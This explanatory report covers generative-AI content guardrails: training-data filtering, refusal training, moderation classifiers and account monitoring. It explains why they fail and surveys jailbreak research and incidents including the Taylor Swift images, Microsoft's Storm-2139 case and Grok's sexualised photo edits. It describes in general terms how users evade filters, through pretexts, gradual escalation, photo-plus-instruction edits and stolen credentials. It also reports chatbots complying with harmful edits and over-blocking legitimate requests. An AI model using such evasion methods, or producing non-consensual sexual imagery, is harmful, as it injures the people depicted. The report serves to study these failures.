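# Circumventing content guardrails in generative AI to produce misinformation, hate speech and sexual content

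## How do content guardrails work, and why do they fail?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. The companies that offer it to the public prohibit some content, including sexual images of real people made without their consent, hateful material and content meant to deceive. A guardrail is any control meant to stop a model, or a product built on it, from producing prohibited content. Developers place guardrails at several points, from choosing training data to suspending accounts. No guardrail blocks all prohibited content, and most no longer apply once someone downloads a model onto their own computer.

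This section uses the following terms for the main kinds of prohibited content. Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery means AI-made sexual or nude depictions of a real person, created or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children, and many legal systems count AI-made imagery as CSAM. Hateful material attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnic minority. Misinformation is false or misleading content, and it is disinformation when the person spreading it intends to deceive.

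### Generators, and where they run

A text generator such as ChatGPT uses a large language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a word. It generates text by repeating that prediction. Many image generators work by diffusion. During training, software adds noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's written request (the prompt). Other image generators build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Video generators extend these methods across many frames, often with sound. Many image and video products also accept a photograph as a starting point, which lets ordinary users edit pictures of real people.

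Training teaches a model which outputs fit which requests, but not which outputs are allowed, so the developer has to add refusals.

Where the model runs matters as much as how it works. A hosted model, such as ChatGPT's image generator or Google's Gemini, runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can inspect both the user's requests and the results. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training, and run or change the model outside the developer's control. Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators first released in 2022, is open-weight.

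### Four routes to prohibited content

Someone who wants prohibited content can jailbreak a guarded model by wording a request, or a series of requests, so that the model produces what it would normally refuse. The target is usually a mainstream model, a general-purpose one that a company offers to the public under rules against at least some harmful content. The person can also choose a product whose provider has set loose limits, which may not block the content at all.

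A person with some technical skill can instead alter an open-weight model, typically by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it produces. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter (or LoRA), a small file of extra parameters that gives an existing model a new subject or style, such as one person's likeness. People without that skill can pay for a purpose-built tool, which is a model, app or service that somebody has adapted or advertised for content that mainstream providers prohibit. Some offer nudification, the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude or sexual image.

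In practice the routes overlap. A paid site may run on an altered open-weight model or pass its customers' requests to a mainstream one. The company behind the chatbot Grok, long known as xAI, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. It evidently expects some sites to pass requests to Grok, since its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids customers to run websites that sell rule-breaking Grok output. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require prior approval for any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models.

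### The layers, from training data to accounts

The earliest control is the choice of training data. A model trained on few sexual images is worse at making them, so developers run classifiers over the training data and discard what the classifiers flag. A classifier is a model that sorts items, such as requests or outputs, into categories such as allowed and prohibited. OpenAI offers a typical one free to outside developers. It takes text or an image and returns a yes-or-no flag for the whole item, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

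Companies differ in how much harmful material they remove from their training data. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce such material, especially sexual content involving minors, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* of September 2026. (A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a product and which safeguards the product has.) In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, the video company Runway goes further, saying it aims to exclude all sexual content from its training data, whether of minors or adults.

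Early image models had much weaker filtering. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned web images that developers had used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. Anyone who had downloaded the images for training had probably downloaded illegal ones without knowing it. Thiel identified more than 3,200 suspected items, and outside checks confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024. Models already trained on the images stayed in circulation, and removing links from the list did not undo what those models had learned.

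Data filtering also works better for some kinds of content than for others. Nudity is visible, so developers can leave most of it out of the training data. But they can't leave out the streets, crowds and uniforms that make up a faked news photograph, or the ordinary words that make up a hateful leaflet, and still have a useful model.

After the main training run, developers train the model to refuse prohibited requests. They show it examples of good responses, then reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists both steps, along with filtering of the data and of the finished product. OpenAI has trained some models to turn a prohibited request into a permitted one instead of refusing, so the user gets a different picture from the one they asked for.

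Refusal training makes a model likely to refuse prohibited requests but doesn't guarantee it, so hosted products add moderation, the part of the guardrails that checks requests, outputs and accounts while a product is in use. The crudest check searches a request for forbidden words. Classifiers do better because they assess the meaning of the whole prompt, but they do poorly on kinds of material missing from their training data. OpenAI has recently replaced the classifiers in its first check with large language models that compare each request with the company's written policy. It also analyses an uploaded photograph together with the accompanying instruction, because each can be harmless alone but together request a prohibited edit.

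Another check examines the finished image before the user receives it, to catch prohibited images that came from innocuous prompts. Video needs more of these checks. According to the *Sora 2* system card, OpenAI ran prompts, output frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions through safety models for its Sora video generator. OpenAI has since closed the Sora app.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much prohibited content the checks on prompts and images each catch. OpenAI staff generated 3,112 images from prompts they had designed to produce prohibited ones. An AI grader judged each image ten times and found that 685 (22%) broke the rules. The prompt check caught 77.2% of these, the image check caught 87.3%, and the two together caught 96.1%, missing 27 images.

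If the two checks erred independently, together they would miss 2.9% of the prohibited images (0.228 × 0.127), but OpenAI found that they missed 3.9%. The difference is only about seven images, but it is in the expected direction. A request that is hard to recognise as prohibited will often produce an image that is also hard to recognise, so adding a second check helps less than its own score suggests.

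According to the same card, only 6.7% of images broke the rules in "thinking mode", where the model reasons before it draws and has had the training to make requests safe. But the checks caught a smaller share of those images, 87.5%, so 0.84% of all images were prohibited and would have reached the user, almost the same as the 0.87% in standard mode. The training seems to have mostly removed cases that the filters would have blocked anyway, and left the ones that are harder to catch.

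By September, with Images 2.5, 1.09% of hostile prompts led to a prohibited image reaching the user in one version of the model and 1.41% in the other. Images 2.0 scored 1.64% on the same test, a difference that OpenAI does not count as statistically significant. The April and September measures differ, so their figures cannot be compared directly. With the better-scoring version, the filters blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts, and only 10.4% led to a harmless picture. For hateful prompts, the filters blocked 11.9%, and 87.7% led to a picture that an automated grader passed as safe. Protection against sexual images therefore depends almost entirely on blocking. The result for hateful images depends on whether the grader detects hateful content, and OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may contain errors.

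These results come from a company's tests of its own product on a fixed set of prompts. They do not measure the rate at which ordinary users encounter prohibited images, which is surely far lower, or the success rate of a determined person who changes approach after each refusal, which may well be higher.

Limits on real people's likenesses are a separate guardrail, since whether an image is objectionable may depend on whom it shows. OpenAI forbids using anyone's realistic image or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". As a check, Google requires users to record themselves speaking a series of numbers before they can make a video avatar with its Gemini Omni model, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. Google also held back the tools for altering speech while it tested them. Both companies embed invisible watermarks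 in their output, which do not prevent fakes but can help people identify them later.

The last layer is account monitoring. A provider that reviews an account over weeks can notice patterns that other checks may miss, since those mostly deal with one request at a time. Google uses both automated systems and human reviewers for this, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. To detect CSAM, OpenAI compares files with digital fingerprints of known material and runs a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to find new material, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. Both OpenAI and SpaceXSI report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Outsiders have had little way to judge how well this detection works. Fewer than five commercial classifiers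 for new CSAM exist, and their makers have published little about their accuracy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety*.

A user who breaks the rules may lose their account, though OpenAI allows appeals. Losing an account hurts a business that depends on it but has little effect on someone who can open another free one in a few minutes.

### What a download removes

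Most of these layers belong to the service and not to the model. When someone downloads an open-weight model, the service stays behind.

| Layer | Where it operates | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | In the model's parameters | Remains, though fine-tuning can supply what the filter left out |
| Training to refuse | In the model's parameters | Remains, though fine-tuning can undo it |
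| Check on the request | On the provider's computers | Gone, unless the user chooses to run one |
| Check on the output | On the provider's computers, or in a separate program | Gone, or optional |
| Limits on likenesses | Mostly in the product and its rules | Gone, apart from licence terms |
| Monitoring of accounts | On the provider's computers | Gone |

Stable Diffusion's safety checker is a separate classifier that identifies sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, according to CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*. The generator produces the same images with or without the checker, and whoever runs the program decides whether to use it.

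In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested eight open image models, without outside filters, on 6,432 risky prompts. They generated two images per prompt and counted a failure if at least one contained the prohibited element. Averaged over 14 categories, the failure rate ranged from 77% to 92% across the models. These rates are high partly because the researchers had first discarded prompts that did not produce the intended content from two of the eight models, and because the categories include copyrighted cartoon characters and pictures of politicians, which few people would consider as serious as sexual abuse.

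The differences between models are more informative than the average. Explicit pornographic prompts succeeded 98% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the earliest model tested, and 21% of the time with PixArt-alpha. Zhang and colleagues' averages support their argument that more capable models tend to be riskier, but their results for explicit pornography do not, because the oldest model had the highest success rate. Differences in training data are a plausible reason for the gap. If so, data filtering is the only guardrail that still has a noticeable effect after a model is downloaded.

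Researchers have also tried to build the protection into the model, for example by erasing a concept from its parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested nine such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The best method against pornography cut the success rate of prompts for it from 98% to 3%, but 40% of prompts for illegal activities still worked. Another method cut the success rate for violent images to 1%, but its images matched their prompts less well than those of any other method. No method handled every category, nor did any of the five external filters in the same study. Anyone who has the parameters can also retrain them to remove the protection, or use an earlier copy that lacks it.

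### Where providers draw the line

Providers disagree on what the guardrails are for, as is plain from the rules that three of them had in force in late 2026. Google's rules come from its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| | Google | OpenAI | SpaceXSI (Grok) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content about fictional adults | Prohibits content made for pornography or sexual gratification | Not on the list of prohibited uses, though ChatGPT restricts it | No general ban |
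| Sexual images of real people | Prohibits non-consensual intimate imagery | Prohibits non-consensual intimate content | Prohibits undressing real people or depicting them pornographically |
| Hateful content | Prohibits hate speech | Prohibits harassment and hate-based violence | No item on hate speech; a general ban on harmful or abusive activity |
| Deception | Prohibits impersonation and misleading claims made to deceive | Prohibits deceit, impersonation and election interference | Prohibits deceptive impersonation and fabricated evidence |

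The three are close on sexual images of real people and on anything that sexualises children, but they differ on adult sexual content in general. In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting that an employee said could produce nudity, according to PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025). The setting was one of four video modes. Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'* reported that early users got sexualised scenes and partial nudity, with the most explicit material blurred.

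OpenAI planned to move partly in the same direction. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised erotica for age-verified adults and defended the decision against an outcry (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, *Fortune*). OpenAI postponed the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, then stopped giving a date (Engadget, *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*). The plan seems to have covered only text, and explicit images, audio and video would have remained banned (Parameter, *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and Sora video app in major pivot*).

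In March 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's "Adult Mode" on hold indefinitely. Its advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature, and investors and employees had also objected. The age-estimation system was another obstacle because it mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The service had about 100 million underage users a week, so if that error rate applied to all of them, 12 million minors a week would have been classified as adults. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

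Looser rules are harder to enforce with a filter. If a product forbids all nudity, its filter only needs to recognise nudity, which is fairly tractable. If the product allows some, the filter has to determine whether the person shown is real, is an adult and consented. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, said of Grok in Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* that a company that does not "draw a hard line at anything unpleasant" faces a more complicated problem with more grey areas. A written rule is also only as effective as its enforcement. Around the new year of 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of minors in apparent breach of xAI's own policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026).

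These rules overlap only partly with the law. CSAM is illegal almost everywhere. A growing number of countries criminalize sharing non-consensual intimate imagery, and some also criminalize making it. An erotic story about invented adults is legal in most democracies and breaks only Google's rules. OpenAI prohibits the use of its models for political campaigning, which is legal and a normal part of an election. Hate speech laws vary by country, and much of what German law punishes is protected speech in the United States. Most false statements are legal in every democracy unless they amount to, for example, fraud or defamation.

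The distinction matters when reading statistics, because a count of "policy violations" can include both crimes and dirty jokes. It also matters for providers, who can set and change most of their rules as they like, except where the law forbids the content or, as in the European Union, requires them to have safety measures.

### Small error rates and large numbers

A guardrail can have an excellent score and still fail often. Suppose a filter stops 97% of prohibited attempts, and suppose that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops 20 attempts in a row is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.54. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is the remainder:

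1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46

If a filter is right 97% of the time, a user who tries 20 times has a nearly 50% chance of getting past it at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the attacker's chance of success. Suppose the 3% of failures all come from a few kinds of request that the filter never recognises, and it always blocks every other kind. Someone who repeats one request 20 times then has a 3% chance of success, rather than the 46% that independent attempts would give, because every try has the same result as the first. This effect is a little weaker for image generators, which start from fresh random noise each time and so produce a different picture from the same words. A provider that suspends accounts after repeated violations further reduces the attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts.

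On the other hand, people learn from refusals, and someone who changes the request after each one has better odds on later tries. People also share what worked, so many others can start with a request that has already succeeded. The 46% is best taken as an illustration of how fast small failure rates add up, not as an estimate for any product.

The other calculation concerns people who have done nothing wrong. It assumes a million requests, of which 1% are prohibited, and a filter that catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. The 1% is a prevalence, the share of a defined set of images, posts or people that shows the thing being measured.

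| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Legitimate | 990,000 | 19,800 | 970,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 29,300 | 970,700 |

Of the 29,300 blocks, 19,800 are mistakes, or about two thirds. The share is this high even though the filter is reasonably accurate, because legitimate requests outnumber prohibited ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more mistaken blocks than correct ones. If 10% of requests were prohibited, only about 16% of the same filter's blocks would be mistakes.

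A stricter filter blocks more prohibited requests but also refuses more permitted ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) documents this tradeoff for the GPT‑4o image generator in ChatGPT. On conversations from outside testers who were trying to break the system, 4.5% of cases still produced a prohibited result when only prompt and output blocking was used. Adding the chat model's own refusals reduced that to 2.9%, but raised the share of permitted requests wrongly refused from 5.9% to 14.4%.

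Mistaken blocks often affect people whose legitimate work is close to what the filter prohibits. In a post titled *Nano Banana Pro* on Google's developer forum, a user from the lingerie and sleepwear trade complained that the image generator of that name kept blocking neutral pictures for product display. One complaint can't establish how often this happens, but it shows how a mistaken block can hinder a legitimate business, and why a company with paying customers cannot simply make the filter stricter.

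### Why context defeats filters

Classifiers have been improving, and better ones would help on both sides of this trade-off. But better recognition cannot fix every error, because the fact that separates a permitted image from a prohibited one is often not in the image.

Consent is the clearest case. A nude picture that a performer commissioned of herself could be identical to one that a former partner made from a holiday photograph. A filter may recognise a film star's face and block a request to undress them, but most people are not famous, and a provider has no register of who has agreed to what. Google's check for avatars avoids this problem by asking the person depicted for proof, which works for an avatar of oneself but would be useless for most other pictures of people.

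Filtering hateful language poses a similar problem. The same slur can appear in a threat, a court report about the threat, a history lesson, a novel, or the speech of someone from the group it targets. A filter strict enough to stop the threat will also obstruct historians, but making an exception for historians gives other users a reason to pose as them. Google's rules allow exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. These exceptions are sensible, but they depend on the user's stated purpose, which the provider usually cannot verify.

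Whether generated content is deceptive often depends on how people use it after the model produces it. A realistic picture of a politician in handcuffs can be satire on a comedy site or an illustration in a news report about fakes, but it becomes disinformation when somebody posts it as a photograph of an arrest. The provider cannot tell these cases apart by checking the request and the picture, because the lie is in the caption, which someone else writes later on another company's platform.

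## How do users get mainstream models past moderation?

A provider usually can't verify consent, purpose or later use, so people who want prohibited content try to make their request look like a permitted one. They may give a respectable reason, work toward the content in small steps, split the meaning between text and an image, or exploit a language or custom that the guardrails cover poorly. Some keep trying, and others use someone else's account.

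### Making a request look permitted

The simplest way to disguise a prohibited request is to present it as fiction, research or professional work, or to claim exemption from the usual rules. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites earlier research that gives two reasons why such pretexts can work. Developers train a model both to be useful and to refuse some requests, and a pretext brings these aims into conflict. Refusal training also covers fewer situations than the model can handle, so a model that refuses a direct request for hateful material may not refuse the same request inside a story.

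A user can also start with something harmless and change it a little at a time, as Grok users did with photographs on X. Moderation that checks each request separately may allow every step, because each is acceptable in itself or only slightly worse than the last.

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's chatbot in sustained conversations instead of with single requests. They covered the seven harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. About one attack in three led the chatbot to produce harmful content or help produce it. Results varied widely between products. One refused a certain attack almost every time, while another complied with it about two times in three. Steel and colleagues put this gap at fortyfold, which implies that the stronger product failed less than 2% of the time.

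Photo editing gives users another way past moderation, because the meaning of a request depends on both the photograph and the instruction. A clothing retailer may well ask an image generator to change a model's outfit, but the same instruction attached to a stranger's holiday photograph can produce a sexualised picture of her. OpenAI now checks the photograph and instruction together, but systems that check them separately may miss this.

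Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, described a WIRED investigation that found people using Google and OpenAI chatbots to turn photographs of fully clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, often without the women's consent. On Reddit, users traded methods for altering clothes with Gemini, and one posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to remove her clothing. Reddit has since banned a forum where people exchanged such methods, as Drecksler reported in *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025). A filter that checks only for nudity would let these pictures through, because a bikini is not nudity.

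Refusal training and classifiers both depend on examples, so a provider with many examples in English and few in Amharic is likely to have weaker guardrails in Amharic. The same problem applies to acts that are harmful because of local customs, which the provider may not have thought of as harmful at all.

### Head coverings and dresses

In a test published in October 2026, *Guardian* journalists asked four chatbots to alter AI-generated portraits of women, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab but refused to remove a dress. Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, replying that it could not alter real people's appearance without their permission. When the testers reworded the request, it produced a picture of the woman without her head covering. Claude, which cannot edit images, replied that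 it would not remove a hijab even if it could.

Only Gemini's result involved evading moderation. ChatGPT and Grok did what the testers asked, apparently because their guardrails don't treat a bare head as exposure. Grok described the edit as a fairly simple change of clothing and hair. ChatGPT said its limit was exposing the body, but conceded under questioning that showing a woman's hair can violate her privacy or religious practice. These explanations fit the results, but they are weak evidence of company policy because a chatbot can produce a plausible reason for almost anything it has just done.

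The portraits were of invented women, so the test doesn't show how the products would handle photographs of real women. The test was prompted by an incident in which a member of the French parliament from the far-right National Rally posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Nobody has established which software produced the altered image.

Some products remove head coverings even when the user makes no hostile request. A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, uploaded photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and portrait tools, and 22 replaced the hijab with invented hair, according to Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026). The source is a letter to the newspaper and gives little detail about the method. If the result is right, a likely cause is that the tools learned what a professional portrait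 looks like from pictures in which few women covered their hair.

In November 2026 Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X over sexualised images that she says Grok made of her at other users' request. She alleges that removing her hijab "specifically targeted her religious presentation and identity", according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Her allegations are unproven, but a court may soon have to consider whether such an edit is a harm in itself.

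A more accurate nudity classifier would not stop users from removing religious dress from images of real people. The provider would first have to prohibit such edits when the person has not consented. It would then have to determine whether the person had consented, because a woman may want to see her own portrait without a headscarf.

### Repeated attempts and shared jailbreaks

Persistence works because small moderation failure rates add up over many attempts, and it works better when people share what succeeded. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that the security firm Mindgard still got sexual and violent images from ChatGPT and Grok in 2026. Grok refused when Axios tried the same method, and Mindgard responded that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

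*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best early record of how people shared jailbreaks, and covers ChatGPT's first year. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, which came from 803 accounts. Of these accounts, 79% shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. From September 2023, about three quarters of the jailbreaks appeared on prompt-sharing websites, where newcomers could find them without joining a chat group.

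Shen and colleagues then tried the prompts on six language models with questions from 13 prohibited categories. The five most effective prompts worked 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, and the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days. Across the six models, the success rate was 76% for pornography. It was highest for political lobbying, at 86%, though lobbying is legal and arguably among the least serious of the categories.

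These results cover only text and are out of date, since providers have replaced the models. In *PrompTrend* (2025), prompts from Discord, the most productive source, succeeded only 2.8% of the time. *PrompTrend* used a different test and different models, however, so the results are not exactly comparable.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that most of the criminals who had taken up generative AI used mainstream products rather than ones built for crime. They also found encouraging evidence that guardrails were limiting new kinds of harm, which suggests that working jailbreaks are not always easy to find. But people on these forums mostly want code or help with fraud, so the finding may not apply to people who want fake nudes.

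### The Taylor Swift images

The best-known case of users working together to evade moderation came in late January 2024, when sexual and violent AI-made images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X and the message board 4chan. One post had more than 47 million views before its removal. Graphika, a firm that studies disinformation, traced the images to a 4chan community where a daily challenge encouraged users to make them. Members of a group on the messaging app Telegram had also discussed how to get pornographic pictures of celebrities past the filters of two Microsoft image generators, Designer and Bing Image Creator.

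Suspicion therefore fell on Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the images "alarming and terrible", and the company changed Designer's image model to prevent further abuse. X said it would suspend accounts that spread the pictures, and it blocked searches for Swift's name for two days from 27 January. Users kept reposting the images, which also spread to other platforms. By the end of January, four US senators had introduced a bill to let victims of such forgeries sue.

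In the Swift case, users worked together to get past the filters, so one person's discovery could help the whole group. Microsoft had a strong reason to act only once millions of people had seen the images. Its change could make new images harder to produce with Designer, but it could not remove existing copies or affect other companies' products. In August 2025 *The Verge* reported that Grok Imagine had generated explicit images and videos of Swift from an otherwise innocuous prompt, so users of that product apparently did not have to evade moderation to get them.

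### How much skill misuse takes

*Generative AI Misuse*, by Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google (2024), examines 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. Nearly nine in ten cases exploited what a system can do, such as imitating a voice, and most required minimal expertise. The rest were attacks on the system itself, such as jailbreaks. The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27%), followed by profit (21%) and fraud (18%). The pattern was different for non-consensual intimate imagery, where the goal was profit in 11 recorded instances and harassment in eight.

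Marchal and colleagues found only two real-world attacks on AI systems. In one, artists used a tool to spoil their pictures for any model trained on them without permission. The other involved a chatbot that offered uncensored answers. All four jailbreaks in the data were research demonstrations.

Ordinary users may have jailbroken models more often than the reported cases suggest. Shen and colleagues collected their 1,405 jailbreak prompts in much the same period. News reports describe the fake image or scam call, but outsiders often don't know what its maker typed. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks may have gone unreported. They also classify sexual images of a real person under exploited capabilities, so a case like Swift's can count as ordinary use even if the makers had to get past a filter first.

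The finding about skill is more reliable, and it is troubling for moderation because much of the misuse in the data broke no provider's rules. For example, a campaign can simply ask a model for a picture of a decaying city to use in an attack advertisement.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) later reached a compatible result in a larger study, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, which coded 499 incidents from two public databases. Most of the incidents arose from how people used a system and harmed someone other than the user. Like Marchal and colleagues, they relied on incidents that people chose to report, so their data can't show how common each kind of misuse is.

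### Stolen access

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' login credentials that were exposed in public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services. They altered what the services would do, then sold access along with detailed instructions for making prohibited content.

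The target was the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells businesses access to OpenAI's models. In its amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) alleged that the defendants used the stolen credentials and custom software to break into the computers that run the service. The output included non-consensual intimate images of celebrities and images "depicting misogyny", made with OpenAI's DALL-E image generator, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

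Microsoft describes three tiers. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels, and users made the images. Because only the creators had to understand the guardrails, customers needed no skill, just money and a set of instructions.

Stolen access also undermines the account layer, which assumes that the account holder is the person making the requests. If a provider suspends the account, it cuts off a business whose only fault was leaving a credential exposed, while the intruder moves on to another account. Developer access may also have fewer protections to begin with. Steel and colleagues describe the developer interface as "a thin, permissive floor" beneath the consumer products.

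Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation and unsealed the case in January, according to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025). While monitoring the group's channels, Microsoft saw members speculate about who the defendants were. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame their own associates, and one message claimed that one reselling service had more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, and the sender may have wanted to harm a rival.

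On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. Its legal claims included racketeering and trespass, and it said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in several countries.

Microsoft presents the infighting as proof of a powerful deterrent. The seizure clearly disrupted the group, but its members' alarm is poor evidence that it deterred anyone else, and customers may have found another supplier. Lawsuits are also too slow and expensive to use against more than a few offenders. In July 2026 another provider, xAI, sued a South Carolina man who was already under arrest on charges of sexually exploiting minors, and alleged that he had used Grok to make CSAM, according to Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok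 user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026).

### Do patches and layers answer the problem?

Providers reply that they fix the gaps people report and do not depend on any single guardrail. This reply has some merit, since Microsoft did change Designer, and OpenAI's checks on prompts and images catch more together than either does alone.

Shen and colleagues tested their jailbreak prompts on a patched version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, and 71% of the prompts worked less than 10% of the time. But lightly rewording the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. The patch seems to have detected known wordings better than the requests behind them. OpenAI's newer method, which compares each request with the company's written policy, should be harder to bypass by rewording.

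Updates can also make models easier to misuse. During the audit by Steel and colleagues, a single update to Gemini made some harms easier to produce and others harder, while its overall failure rate stayed roughly the same. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether new models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and almost never complied on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any jailbreak.

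Providers can only patch flaws they know about, and many don't invite reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied how 264 AI companies handle reports of security flaws and found that 36% had no public channel for them. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports of them. Some companies that exclude jailbreaks from these policies accept them elsewhere, and Google has a separate programme for reports of abuse.

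The companies exclude jailbreaks and similar flaws partly because they may be hard to fix. OpenAI's policy excludes problems that "cannot be fixed directly", and Google warns that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". These reasons are candid but hard to reconcile with the assurance that reported gaps get patched. Google also argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is reasonable when someone coaxes a chatbot into swearing, but not when someone makes a fake nude of a classmate, who is harmed without taking part in the session. Li and colleagues found that most reported incidents harm people other than the user.

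A request that nobody has defined as harmful, such as one to remove a hijab, can pass through any number of moderation layers.

The differences between products are the best reason to think providers could do more. In a test of six chatbots on health disinformation, Modi (2026) found that ChatGPT and Claude resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. In the longer conversations that Steel and colleagues used, ChatGPT did less well, while Claude was again among the strongest. But if one chatbot refuses a request, the user can try another, so a careful provider can do little to protect the public while its competitors are less careful.

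## What happened when Grok let users edit photos of real people?

On 29 December 2025, the social network X released a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, its built-in chatbot. The best-known estimate is that Grok made about three million sexualised images in the next eleven days. Regulators in many countries opened investigations, and plaintiffs were still filing lawsuits in November 2026. The plaintiffs and xAI, Grok's developer, disagree about whether users got around Grok's guardrails or xAI had left out the important ones.

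### From the launch to the restrictions

People had asked Grok to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025. Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for *The New York Times* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million from then to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

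On 9 January (8 January in some accounts), X limited making images through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that non-subscribers could still edit images and undress people. They could do this with an editing button on X, or on Grok's separate app and website.

On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users, as Kapoor reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The rule also didn't cover the app or the website, where people could still make sexual images in private. By 19 March xAI had limited image generation there to subscribers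 as well. In June WIRED reported that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) of famous women.

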